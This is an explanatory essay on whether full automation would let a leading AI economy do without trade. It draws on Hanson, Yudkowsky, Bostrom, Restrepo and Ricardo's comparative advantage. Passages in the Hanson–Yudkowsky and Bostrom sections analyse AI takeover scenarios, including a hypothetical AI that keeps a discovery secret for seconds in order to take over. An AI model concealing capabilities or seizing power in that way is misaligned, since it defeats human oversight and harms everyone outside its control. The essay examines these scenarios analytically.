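# Whether full automation would free a leading AI economy from dependence on trade and specialization

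## What it would mean for an economy to stop depending on trade

Every modern country buys much of what it uses from others, including finished goods, machine parts, fuel and designs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, but it could not make advanced computer chips alone without a large fall in productivity, because firms in several countries each carry out a step that the others cannot easily copy. Countries depend on trade partly because none has enough workers, with enough different skills, to do everything at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) may remove that shortage, which raises the question of how much less countries would then need to trade.

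Imagine a country where machines do all the work, and all foreign trade ends, including trade in goods, digital files and payments. Its power stations and robots would keep running until something wore out that only a foreign firm makes. A chip plant might stop within weeks for lack of one chemical. Much of the dispute is over whether the country would then need a month or twenty years to make that chemical itself.

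The answer matters for power as well as living standards. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an openly speculative essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, starts from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and otherwise that is large enough to make complete world domination possible. The obvious route to such an advantage is military force, but Davidson examines a peaceful one, in which the country that leads in AI grows faster than everyone else until it produces more than 99% of global output. He calls this outgrowing the world. If the leader had to buy from other countries to do it, they could slow it down by refusing to sell.

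### Full automation, autarky and dependence

Full automation means that machines can do all economically useful work, mental and physical, without human labor. The economist Pascual Restrepo defines this "can" precisely in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), where he writes the amount done of any type of work as X = L + Q/α. Here L is the human labor that goes into the work, Q is the computing power that the economy assigns to it, and α is the computing power needed to do one unit of it. If α is infinite, machines cannot do the work with any amount of computing power. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the state in which α is finite for every type of work. The formula also covers physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control the necessary hardware and lets Q stand for energy as well as computation.

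In a country on its own, people may keep working after full automation, because leaving some tasks to them can be a better use of scarce computing power than automating those tasks. Knowing how to automate a job also doesn't give the country the capacity to do it. If automating an hour of surgery takes 50 units of computing power and the country has 1,000, it can replace 20 hours of surgery and nothing else. A leader that had the software for every foreign worker's job, but too few chips and robots to run it on, would still be worse off without those workers.

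The leader is the country, bloc or company that is ahead in AI, and in most of the arguments it is a country. The rest of the world is all other economies, which keep trading with one another. An economy that does not trade with others is in autarky.

An economy's dependence on trade is how much it would lose, and for how long, if trade stopped. The volume of trade does not measure this. A country that imports most of its furniture may depend very little on those imports, because its own workshops could replace them within a few months. The same country may spend almost nothing on a foreign lubricant that half its industry cannot run without. An input that production cannot continue without, and that has no quick substitute, is a bottleneck input.

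How long the loss lasts depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. As an illustration rather than an estimate, Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. Output must then double about 1.6 times to recover. At the pace of recent history, with a doubling roughly every 30 years, that takes some 48 years. If output doubles every year, it takes 19 months, and if output doubles every week, which Davidson thinks conceivable at the limits of technology, it takes 11 days. These times assume that the economy keeps growing at its old rate after output falls. Losing a critical input could stop that growth by preventing the economy from building new machines. Recovery could also be faster, because a country that knows a technique exists can often recreate it in less time than its inventors took to develop it.

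### Four claims about a leader without trade

People who say that an automated economy "would not need" the rest of the world may mean any of four things:

1. It can survive without trade.
2. It can keep growing without trade.
3. It can outgrow everyone else without trade.
4. It would be better off without trade.

An example with invented figures shows how much these differ. Suppose the world produces 100 units a year, 40 in the leading country and 60 elsewhere. Trade between the two then stops, and the leader's output falls to 20 and everyone else's to 50.

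Suppose the leader can feed, power and repair itself but cannot make one component that every additional machine needs. It survives, but its output stays at 20. If it learns to make the component, it can grow without trade, but if it and the rest of the world both grow by 10% a year, its share of world output stays at 29%. If it instead grows by 30% a year in autarky while the others grow by 10%, it outgrows the world, passing 99% of world output in the thirty-third year.

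The leader is still not better off. Had trade continued, both sides might have grown by 35% a year, from starting outputs of 40 and 60. The leader's share would have stayed at 40%, but its output would have been higher every year than without trade. Which outcome it should prefer depends on whether it cares about its income or its rank, and a government may well care about both. According to Forethought, the United States would face the same conflict if it blocked sales of its new technology abroad, because its output would fall while its share of future world output rose.

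Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of these claims to answer another. A country might gain from trade without needing it, and it might survive an embargo without being able to overtake the countries that imposed it.

### What trade supplies

Trade gives an economy at least five things: labor, specialized inputs, natural resources, customers and ideas. Full automation replaces labor by definition, but it may or may not replace the other four.

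A country imports labor when migrants arrive, but also when it buys shirts sewn abroad or hires a foreign call center. Under full automation, its own machines can do this work if it has enough of them. In Restrepo's model of such an economy, bottleneck work is work whose price would rise without limit if the economy kept growing and the work did not expand, such as, perhaps, producing energy or advancing science. As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Human labor no longer limits growth, and its share of national income falls toward zero.

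The result is strong, but Restrepo derives it for a single economy and assumes that its computing power grows without bound. The model leaves out who makes the chips and where the copper comes from. It therefore supports the claim that a fully automated country could do without foreign workers, but provides little evidence on whether it could do without foreign suppliers.

Specialized inputs are the machines, parts and materials that only a few firms know how to make. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Forethought asks the reader to imagine the United States having to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips. Unlimited skilled labor would speed that up a great deal, but the country would still lack the machines at first, and some of the work is physical trial and error, which takes time however clever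 the engineers are.

Natural resources are different because no amount of labor can create an ore deposit. A country with abundant machine labor can mine poorer deposits, recycle more, or design products that don't need the missing element. Each option requires energy and equipment, and whether this is a minor burden or a hard limit depends on the material.

Customers matter because many products are cheap only when made in large numbers. A chip factory that serves the whole world can spread its fixed costs over far more chips than one that serves a single country. A growing automated economy could in principle provide demand itself, by buying steel and chips to build more machines. But somebody must still decide to invest and expect to sell the output. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, list the existence of buyers, and of firms willing to produce for them,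 among the unstated assumptions behind forecasts of explosive growth.

Ideas travel with goods, licenses, scientific papers and people who change jobs. A leader with automated researchers could produce many more ideas of its own, and in Restrepo's extension of the model to science, the pace of discovery eventually follows the growth of computing power. But foreign ideas could still be useful to the leader. The economist Robin Hanson argues that economies grow only together, largely because each takes so much from the others. In autarky, the leader would have to do without the rest of the world's new discoveries unless it made them itself.

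### How far automation had come by December 2026

By late 2026, software agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) could often finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that this figure had reached about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. Stronger models have come out since. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined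 research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

AI agents had uneven success even inside the companies that build them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from real work inside two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those that OpenAI observed and 41 times those that Google observed. A country that meant to run itself on machines would need them to handle real work, which is messier than tests that a computer can grade.

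AI models also fall short at ordinary office work. The research organization Epoch AI gave models its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard for an employee. The gap was wider on tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic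 released in November, could fully automate AI research and development.

Automation of physical work lagged well behind, and robots did only a small part of what human hands do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged the newest Claude model to be "almost" AGI, but by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer. That definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and most whole jobs.

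While a leader has plenty of AI but few robots, it has more reason to trade, because most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. Forethought therefore expects that most manufacturing would take place outside the United States even if it led in AGI by a wide margin, with American AI systems instructing German workers in German factories. Partial automation could thus deepen the leader's dependence on trade for some years before full automation reduced it.

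### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth greatly. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the 2.0% in typical medium-run projections. In a scenario of rapid progress, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still forecast annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050. To explain why they expected no sharp break from past trends, economists cited slow adoption, an aging population, policy responses, possible infrastructure bottlenecks and the record of earlier technologies.

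These forecasts do not quite address full automation, because in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. The scenario also describes what machines could do, not what firms and governments would let them do. The respondents disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive, so better machines alone may not settle the dispute between the two camps. The dispute matters because the growth rate determines how long a sacrifice of output would last. At 3.5% a year, an economy that lost two thirds of its output would need about 32 years to grow back.

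Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. A standard textbook model produces it once capital can replace labor, because labor then no longer limits what additional capital can produce. They doubt that it will happen soon and that the other necessary conditions will be met, such as fast automation across the whole economy and an end to heavy spending on things that remain scarce. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. That is still fast, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. They decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The case for a self-sufficient leader thus depends on a degree of automation that no country has reached, and the versions in which the leader recovers from autarky within months also require growth far beyond what most economists expect.

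## The argument that economies grow only together

The best-known case against a self-sufficient leader is Robin Hanson's *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, expanded 2001), in which he accused his fellow futurists of imagining societies and machines that depend on one another far less than is realistic. His examples include space colonies that supply nearly all their own materials, refrigerator-sized factories that can make anything, and what he calls a local singularity, in which a small country or large company makes one sudden advance after another until it is big enough to take over everything.

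Hanson does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People became rich by specializing and trading, first within towns and then across the world.
2. Each region's advances depend on advances made in all the others.
3. When regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.
4. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small connected groups, which remain far ahead.
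5. A group could therefore outgrow everyone else only with a technology that is both powerful and self-contained.
6. The world has not yet seen such a technology.

The argument starts with goods. Firms ship parts and materials around the world at a cost that looks extravagant because specialists who work close together get better at their work much faster than scattered ones. The second step is that ideas also depend on the size of the whole economy. For example, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can spend more on the problem. Hibbert (2000), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, thought the essay should have put more weight on this second step, since people rely on one another for inventions as well as for goods.

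Hanson accepts that growth could speed up a great deal. By his estimates, the world economy doubled every 200,000 years or so before farming, every thousand years from then until the industrial revolution, and about every 15 years in the twentieth century. But he doubts that one small part of the world could speed up alone. For that to happen, a small group would have to be able to keep making progress in some field at will, relying only on earlier progress in that field. That progress would also have to be enough, without help from any other field, to let the group take over.

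Hanson also suggests why futurists overlook all this. Cells make most of what they need, and until a few centuries ago most people lived in small tribes that did the same. Human minds evolved in those conditions, so futurists who imagine a country or a colony may unconsciously picture a self-sufficient tribe. As evidence, Hanson points to how willing people are to restrict foreign trade, apparently without realizing how much of their wealth comes from it.

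The diagnosis may be correct, but it cannot show that a self-sufficient leader is impossible. Hanson grants that a high degree of autarky is physically possible and asks whether anyone would find it worth the cost. The cost would matter to a country that wants to be rich, but a government that cared more about its rank among countries than about its income might accept it.

### Why the leading country is not far ahead

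Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Hanson on these questions in 2008 and returned to them in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the country that knows the most should pull further and further ahead, and Yudkowsky asked why none has.

His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import techniques that others had already developed. He contrasts this with early humans and chimpanzees, where the gap kept widening because genetic improvements in the human line never reached chimpanzees.

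Hanson and Yudkowsky explain the same fact differently. Hanson argues that the leader cannot outgrow other countries because it needs their ideas, while Yudkowsky argues that the others keep up because they get the leader's ideas. Both explanations can be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the leader and the rest of the world each grow by 10% a year while ideas flow freely. The flow then stops, and growth falls to 8% in the leader and 4% elsewhere. The leader did need foreign ideas, since it now grows more slowly, but its size relative to the others also doubles about every 18 years. To show that the leader cannot outgrow the world, one would therefore have to show that isolation hurts it about as much as it hurts everyone else, not just that isolation hurts it.

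Some historical evidence supports the claim that isolated regions fall behind. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom notes that wheeled vehicles appeared in Europe and Mesopotamia around 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus. He also describes how China kept its monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years, partly by making it a capital offense to reveal the techniques. Silk brought in money, but knowing how to make it did not help China invent the next technology, so this knowledge was self-contained but not powerful in Hanson's sense.

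The owner of a powerful discovery usually earns more by selling it than by keeping it secret. Yudkowsky gives the example of the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping it to himself. But the incentive reverses if the owner can exploit the discovery quickly enough. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that finds a simple trick and five seconds later has superintelligence and molecular manufacturing, though he considers this example too extreme to be plausible. A rival might offer a billion dollars for the trick, but the AI would gain far more by keeping quiet for five seconds and taking over.

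This reply is much weaker if a country needs years to outgrow the rest of the world. During those years it may have to buy foreign chips or machines, and selling its discoveries is one way to pay for them.

### Whether AI systems would share what they learn

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky gave another reason to expect one project to run ahead alone. He argued that AI systems of different designs could hardly trade knowledge. Two systems that had each formed a concept of an apple would in effect store it in different languages, so a programmer would find it easier to let a new system learn from examples than to import what another system knew.

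Hanson (2008), in *Shared AI Wins*, replied that new technologies usually start out in many styles and then converge. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes once looked like serious options. As standards form, developers who follow them can build on one another's improvements, and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. Hanson also thought that a clever design would not get an AI far without a huge stock of accumulated content, which developers working alone from scratch rarely manage to build.

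Yudkowsky later said that open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared code, had moved him significantly toward thinking that a shared intelligence explosion was at least conceivable. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. He described two extreme versions and warned that a real one could mix features of both.

| | Local explosion | Global explosion |
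|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AI systems | Designs differ too much for systems to share knowledge cheaply | Systems trade code and knowledge freely |
| Leading projects | Few, and they publish little | Many, and they keep few discoveries secret |
| Main source of progress | The leading system's work on itself | The whole economy of AI systems |
| Very large systems | Remain unified | Split into parts with their own goals |
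| The leader's advantage | Grows suddenly toward the end | Stays small because others catch up |

Yudkowsky still leaned toward the local version, mostly because he expected each improvement in an AI's abilities to produce large further improvements. If those further improvements are large enough, a lead of a few days could become decisive whatever the other features are. He also thought policy might determine the outcome, for example by giving one project much more money and computing power than its rivals.

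The AI systems that companies have built since then fit neither side's expectations well. In 2001 Hanson predicted that software would be collectively much smarter than people long before anyone made a single program that could pass for a human in conversation. Instead, companies built general-purpose language models that can each converse, write code and answer questions about most subjects. Hanson was more accurate about content, because these models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But that need does little to make a leader depend on trade, because foreign countries that stop sending new text cannot take back what the leader has already copied.

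Even a global explosion might leave most people out. Yudkowsky compares humans in that scenario to poor countries whose laws keep foreign investment out, because discoveries about how to think better would not transfer easily to human brains. A reader commenting in *Seq Rerun Dreams of Autarky*, a later online discussion of Hanson's essay, argues similarly that an AI that needed faster partners could copy itself more easily than it could bring people up to speed. If so, the division of labor could become finer than it is today but take place largely among machines in one country.

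### Why earlier leaders did not take over

Bostrom adds two explanations for why no state or company has come to dominate the world. One is that rivals imitate the leader. He looks at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb, human spaceflight and the intercontinental missile, and finds that the slower country was between one month and five years behind. Spying, published information and knowing that the technology could work often helped it catch up.

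Bostrom's other explanation is that organizations become hard to control as they grow. Bureaucracy wastes effort, employees pursue their own interests, and some sell secrets or leave for a competitor. Members of a group that tries to seize power also risk being shut out later by their own allies. If sixty members out of a hundred can shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later shut out the remaining twenty-five, so all hundred have a reason to keep to the existing rules.

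Some leading states might have been able to dominate and did not try. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been able to gain a decisive military advantage. It could have destroyed any rival's nuclear industry, or threatened to. But states rarely risk everything they have for a chance at much more, they are unsure how such plans will end, and the human toll would have been almost unthinkable.

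An AI system might escape several of these limits. Its parts need not have interests of their own, so competitors would have no unhappy employees to hire or bribe. Imitation could also become harder as the leader pulls further ahead, because a follower may lack the equipment or understanding to use what it copies. Bostrom compares this to a cyclist who falls too far behind the other riders to be sheltered from the wind.

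He also shows how a modest lead could become decisive. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to far surpass people. A project that starts six months ahead will then finish three months before its rival reaches the stage of rapid self-improvement.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that an organization made up of copies of one AI might grow far larger than any firm today, because the copies would have the same goals and could ask each other for honest information. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in the discussion below the essay that people in large companies also get in each other's way because the overall plan is too complicated to explain to everyone, a problem that identical goals would not fix. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Hanson had remarked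 that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly.

These arguments apply best to a single AI system or a company run by one. After full automation, a leading country would still contain rival firms, government departments and voters with different goals, who would disagree about what to sell abroad and to whom.

After reading Bostrom's book, Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, but he still did not believe that a single machine built by a single project would suddenly overtake the world. In *Foom update* (2022; "foom" is the debate's nickname for such a sudden takeover), he observed that people have usually worked out how to control powerful inventions only after they had real examples to study. Nobody in the year 1000, for example, could have usefully planned how to control cars.

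### Which steps survive full automation

Bostrom's book contains a simple equation that helps to locate the disagreement. An AI improves at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by how strongly it resists improvement. The effort has three sources:

O = O(system) + O(project) + O(world)

An AI can be improved by its own work, by the team that builds it, and by everyone else. Hanson in effect expects everyone else's contribution to remain the largest. Bostrom thinks the AI's own contribution could overtake the other two combined. In one of his illustrations, outside effort is constant and an AI at first doubles in ability every 18 months, with each gain making the next one easier. Once the AI contributes as much as all outside effort, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months it is a thousand times more capable.

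The plus signs reflect a strong assumption that enough effort from one source can make up for the absence of another. Research may often work that way, but much of specialization does not. If a chip plant needs both a design and a foreign machine, and the machine is unavailable, even ten times as many designers will not produce any chips until someone builds a replacement.

Full automation weakens Hanson's claim about small isolated regions more than his other claims. Their main handicap was presumably that they had few people, and so few inventors. A leader with enough computing power could run more AI researchers than the rest of the world has scientists, so it would not have this handicap.

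Full automation also removes one of the reasons for specialization. People need years to learn a trade and can master only a few, whereas a computer can load a copy of any skill that a machine has learned. But firms also specialize because equipment is expensive, because they learn from making the same thing many times, and because their suppliers are nearby. Those reasons apply whether people or machines do the work. They favor having specialized firms, but those firms need not be abroad, and a large enough leading economy might have most of them at home.

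Hanson's observation that connected groups gain too does not depend on human limits, so a country that trades should still do better than one that does not, even if everyone has the same machines. But the observation requires that both groups can use the new technology. If a leader kept its best AI to itself, the comparison would be between its own automated economy and a larger world economy that still relied on people, and Hanson gives no reason why the larger one must win.

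Full automation also weakens one of Hanson's reasons for doubt. In 2001 he wrote that a self-contained factory would need to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control and recovery from errors, and that this required far more advanced AI than existed at the time. Full automation includes such AI by definition, but the factory would still need the right materials and parts.

Improving AI software is the most promising candidate for a technology that is both powerful and self-contained, since a company can do it on chips it already owns. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone from one that also improves chip technology and from a "full-stack" one that involves the wider industrial base. An explosion that included chip technology would most likely involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands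 as well as the United States. A full-stack explosion might rely heavily on China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and permissive rules.

The software explosion needs the fewest foreign partners, but better software does not by itself produce steel, food or power stations. A country cannot reach 99% of world output without producing vast amounts of them. To outgrow the world, the leader would have to turn its lead in software into a lead in physical production, where it depends most on other countries.

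## Comparative advantage when one economy is better at everything

If the leader did extend its lead in software to farms, mines and factories, its machines might become better than anyone else's workers at making everything. Economists correctly point out that a country can still gain by importing goods it could make better itself, but the gain can be too small to matter.

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partner. Opportunity cost is what a country must give up to make one more unit of something. A country can have a comparative advantage even if it is worse than its partner at making everything.

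### Ricardo's result

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), imagined England and Portugal each making cloth and wine. In England, a certain amount of cloth took 100 men a year to make, and a certain amount of wine took 120. In Portugal, the same cloth took 90 men and the same wine took 80. Portugal was better at both, but it still gained by buying English cloth, because its workers could get more cloth by making wine to trade than by weaving.

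The same reasoning applies to an automated leader. Suppose that the leader and the rest of the world can each make robots or grain, with these invented figures:

| | Robots per hour | Grain per hour | Cost of one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 20 | 2 grain |
| Rest of the world | 1 | 4 | 4 grain |

The leader is ten times better at making robots and five times better at growing grain. Both it and the rest of the world gain from trading at 3 grain per robot. The leader gets 3 grain for each robot it sells, but could grow only 2 more by building one robot fewer. The rest of the world gives 3 grain for a robot and would have to give up 4 to build one itself.

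*The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff 2007) lists the assumptions of the textbook version. There are two countries, two goods and one input, labor. An hour of labor always yields the same amount, however much a country already makes, and competition keeps prices equal to costs. Each country has a fixed number of hours, and workers can change jobs but cannot cross the border. The simplest version also leaves out shipping costs.

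A leader that is better at everything still gains from trade unless it is better by the same factor at every good. If the leader learned to grow 40 grain an hour, it would be ten times better at both goods. Building a robot would then mean giving up 4 grain everywhere, and trade would stop. If it learned to grow 60, trade would start again in the other direction, with the leader selling grain and buying robots from people who build them a tenth as fast. Ricardo described both outcomes for an England that found a better way to make wine. Trade based on differences in productivity would also end if the leader gave everyone its machines and all countries became equally productive.

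### Why the larger economy gains so little

The example so far leaves out how large each side is. Suppose the leader has 10,000 hours of labor and the rest of the world has 100. The leader could make 100,000 robots, and the rest could make 100 robots or 400 units of grain.

At a price of 3 grain per robot, the rest can grow 400 grain and sell it for 133 robots instead of building 100 itself, a gain of a third. The leader would need 20 hours to grow that grain, enough time to build 200 robots. Buying the grain therefore saves it 67 robots, or less than 0.1% of what it can make. The theorem guarantees some gain from trade, but the gain may be too small to matter.

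The leader would probably not get even that much. It wants far more than 400 grain, so it has to grow most of its own, giving up half a robot for each unit. If imported grain sells for a third of a robot, the leader's buyers will compete for it until the price reaches half a robot. The rest then gets 200 robots for its 400 grain, twice what it could have built, and the leader gains nothing. Deardorff describes this as one of the model's two possible outcomes. When one country is too small to meet the other's demand, the world price equals the larger country's own cost, and the larger country neither gains nor loses from trade.

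The leader could try to keep some of the gain by taxing imports. Cheng, Sachs and Yang find in *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model* that a country that makes both goods would want a tariff, while its specialized partner would prefer free trade. But the two sides together gain only 100 robots, whatever price they trade at. Even if the leader captured the whole gain, it would add just 0.1% to its output.

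The leader does better when the rest of the world is large. In the next table the leader always has 10,000 hours, and each side spends half its income on robots and half on grain.

| Hours in the rest of the world | Price of a robot | Leader's gain | Gain of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 grain | None | Twice as many robots |
| 50,000 | 2 grain | None | Twice as many robots |
| 75,000 | 3 grain | 50% more grain | A third more robots |
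| 100,000 | 4 grain | Twice as much grain | None |

In this example the leader gains nothing from trade once it produces more than half of the world's output. The cutoff would be less sharp with thousands of goods, because the leader would stop importing them one at a time. In the version of the model with a range of goods that Deardorff describes, a country whose labor force grows begins to export goods it used to import.

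A leader with a quarter of world output thus has a real reason to trade, and the reason weakens as it outgrows everyone else. Ricardo's theorem is sometimes offered as proof that a dominant economy would still need its partners. For an economy that is already dominant, the same theory predicts that most of the benefit goes to the partners. (Actual estimates of the gains from trade also count things that this model leaves out, such as inputs that only one country can make.)

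### Trading costs and the case of the ants

Small gains from trade are easily lost. If half the grain spoiled on the way, the rest of the world would receive only 100 robots for its harvest, as many as it could build itself. Trade would also end if running the port used up more than 100 robots a year, which is only a thousandth of what the leader can produce. Cheng and colleagues find that in a world of three countries, one that trades inefficiently may be left out of trade altogether.

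Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that humans don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, and that the difference in power has little to do with it. She is replying to people who expect advanced AI to ignore humans, and who often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing other insects away from crops or carrying glue into cracks. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States. Humans don't hire the ants because they can't tell them what to do or promise them payment.

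Grace thinks it is misleading to compare people dealing with AI to ants dealing with humans, since AI systems can talk to people. But she admits that people may be worse placed than ants in one respect, because ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas people may eventually have no skill that AI lacks.

Steve Newman points out in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that an AI might also finish many jobs in less time than it would take to describe them to a person, even before counting the time spent finding someone and agreeing on a price. This objection is strong for an hour of office work but much weaker for a shipload of copper, which needs one contract and little explanation. Countries that sell bulk goods should therefore lose less to this overhead than workers who sell their time.

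Shipping delays could matter more to countries. If the leader's economy doubled every month, capital invested at home would grow to about 2.6 times its size during a six-week sea voyage. A leader that paid for goods when they left port would need a very large discount to make importing worthwhile. Trade might still be worthwhile if sellers in slower-growing countries accepted payment on arrival.

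### When the leader can copy its workers

In Ricardo's model, each country has a fixed number of workers, which is a reasonable assumption for people over a few years. A reader commenting on *What about the horses* objects that the supply of machines is much more flexible. In the example, the leader needs only 20 extra hours of machine labor to replace all the grain it imports. If its machine workforce grew by 30% a year, it would add those hours in about three days.

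Labor still has an opportunity cost when machines can be copied, because each additional machine uses chips, energy, land and materials that the leading economy could have used for something else. The leader would therefore still gain from importing grain if foreigners could supply it more cheaply than its own machines could.

Restrepo calculates wages from the computing power that human work saves. If a machine would need α units of computing power to do a unit of work, and each unit of computing power adds A to the economy's output, the wage for that work tends toward A × α. In the earlier example, an hour of surgery takes a machine 50 units. If each unit adds $3 of output, a human surgeon earns about $150 an hour, because a hospital that had to pay more would use a machine. Work that remains entirely human pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise firms would automate it.

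As computing power expands, A settles at a constant level. Wages therefore stop rising while output keeps growing, so labor's share of income tends toward zero.

Restrepo explains that machines must eventually do some of every part of bottleneck work, because any part that only people did would stay fixed and hold back growth. For this kind of work, the division of labor that Ricardo's principle might seem to imply, with people specializing in some essential work and machines doing the rest, therefore cannot last. Restrepo compares the AI side to a large country that makes both goods and so sets their relative price.

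This is the leader's position in the robot example. An hour of foreign labor yields 4 grain, which sells for 2 robots. The leader's machines could grow that grain in a fifth of an hour, but they could build 2 robots in the same time. The foreign worker therefore earns the same number of robots that the leader would give up by growing the grain itself.

How soon the limit arrives depends on how much computing power there is. Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023, and AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But in the model, labor becomes negligible only after computing power has grown enormously, and until then the leading economy could have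 good reason to buy foreign work.

Ricardo also assumed that workers and capital mostly stay in their own country. He wrote that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would benefit if the capital and labor used for English cloth moved to Portugal. This did not happen because people were attached to home and feared losing property they could not watch over. The first obstacle does not apply to AI software, which can run wherever there are chips, but its owners may still hesitate to put expensive data centers under a foreign government. If they built them there anyway, production would go wherever land and energy were best, and the host country would earn rent and taxes even if nobody there had a job.

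### The dispute over human work

Most recent writing about comparative advantage and AI concerns workers rather than countries. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. In his best-known example, a unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces only $200. It still makes sense to use the AI as an engineer and let the human see the patient, because together they then produce $2,200 an hour.

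When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. That outcome requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting the land and energy available to data centers. A general shortage of energy would not qualify, because people need energy too, and AI companies might outbid them for it.

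The example changes if firms can build more computing power. Suppose supplying another unit for the hour costs $500. Firms will add AI doctors until an AI appointment is worth only $500. A human appointment, still worth a fifth as much, will then be worth $100. If the cost drops to $50, the human doctor earns $10. The human keeps a comparative advantage throughout, but may no longer earn enough to live on. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the same point, that we cannot infer the level of wages or the number of jobs from the principle.

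Smith argues that no amount of computing power would make comparative advantage irrelevant. A richer society demands more from AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses and makes it wasteful to use AI for anything else. Restrepo's model partly supports this argument, since computing power always keeps some value. But it contradicts the idea that this value rises without limit, because output in the model grows only in proportion to computing power. Smith himself recommends a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

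The dispute therefore depends largely on how scarce chips will be. Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A 2026 Econlib essay argues that chips are also approaching a physical limit. It compares today's spacing between transistor gates, about 48 nanometers, with the smallest possible gate, about 0.34 nanometers, and concludes that density can improve at most 140-fold. But that is a ratio of lengths, and transistors are spread over an area, so the same reasoning would allow about 20,000 times as many in the same space. An automated economy could also build more chips of the existing kind, so neither argument shows that computing power must stay scarce for long.

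Newman points out that most work uses up something besides labor, and that machines may waste less of it. This difficulty applies directly to countries. Suppose a foreign factory makes 10 motors from a ton of copper and the leader's factory makes 15. If copper is expensive enough, the foreign factory cannot compete for it even if its workers accept no pay, and its country would do better to sell the copper.

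### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual counterexample to Smith's optimism, because they must have had a comparative advantage in something and engines still replaced them. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that horses were among the most common objections to his claim that AI would not make human labor worthless.

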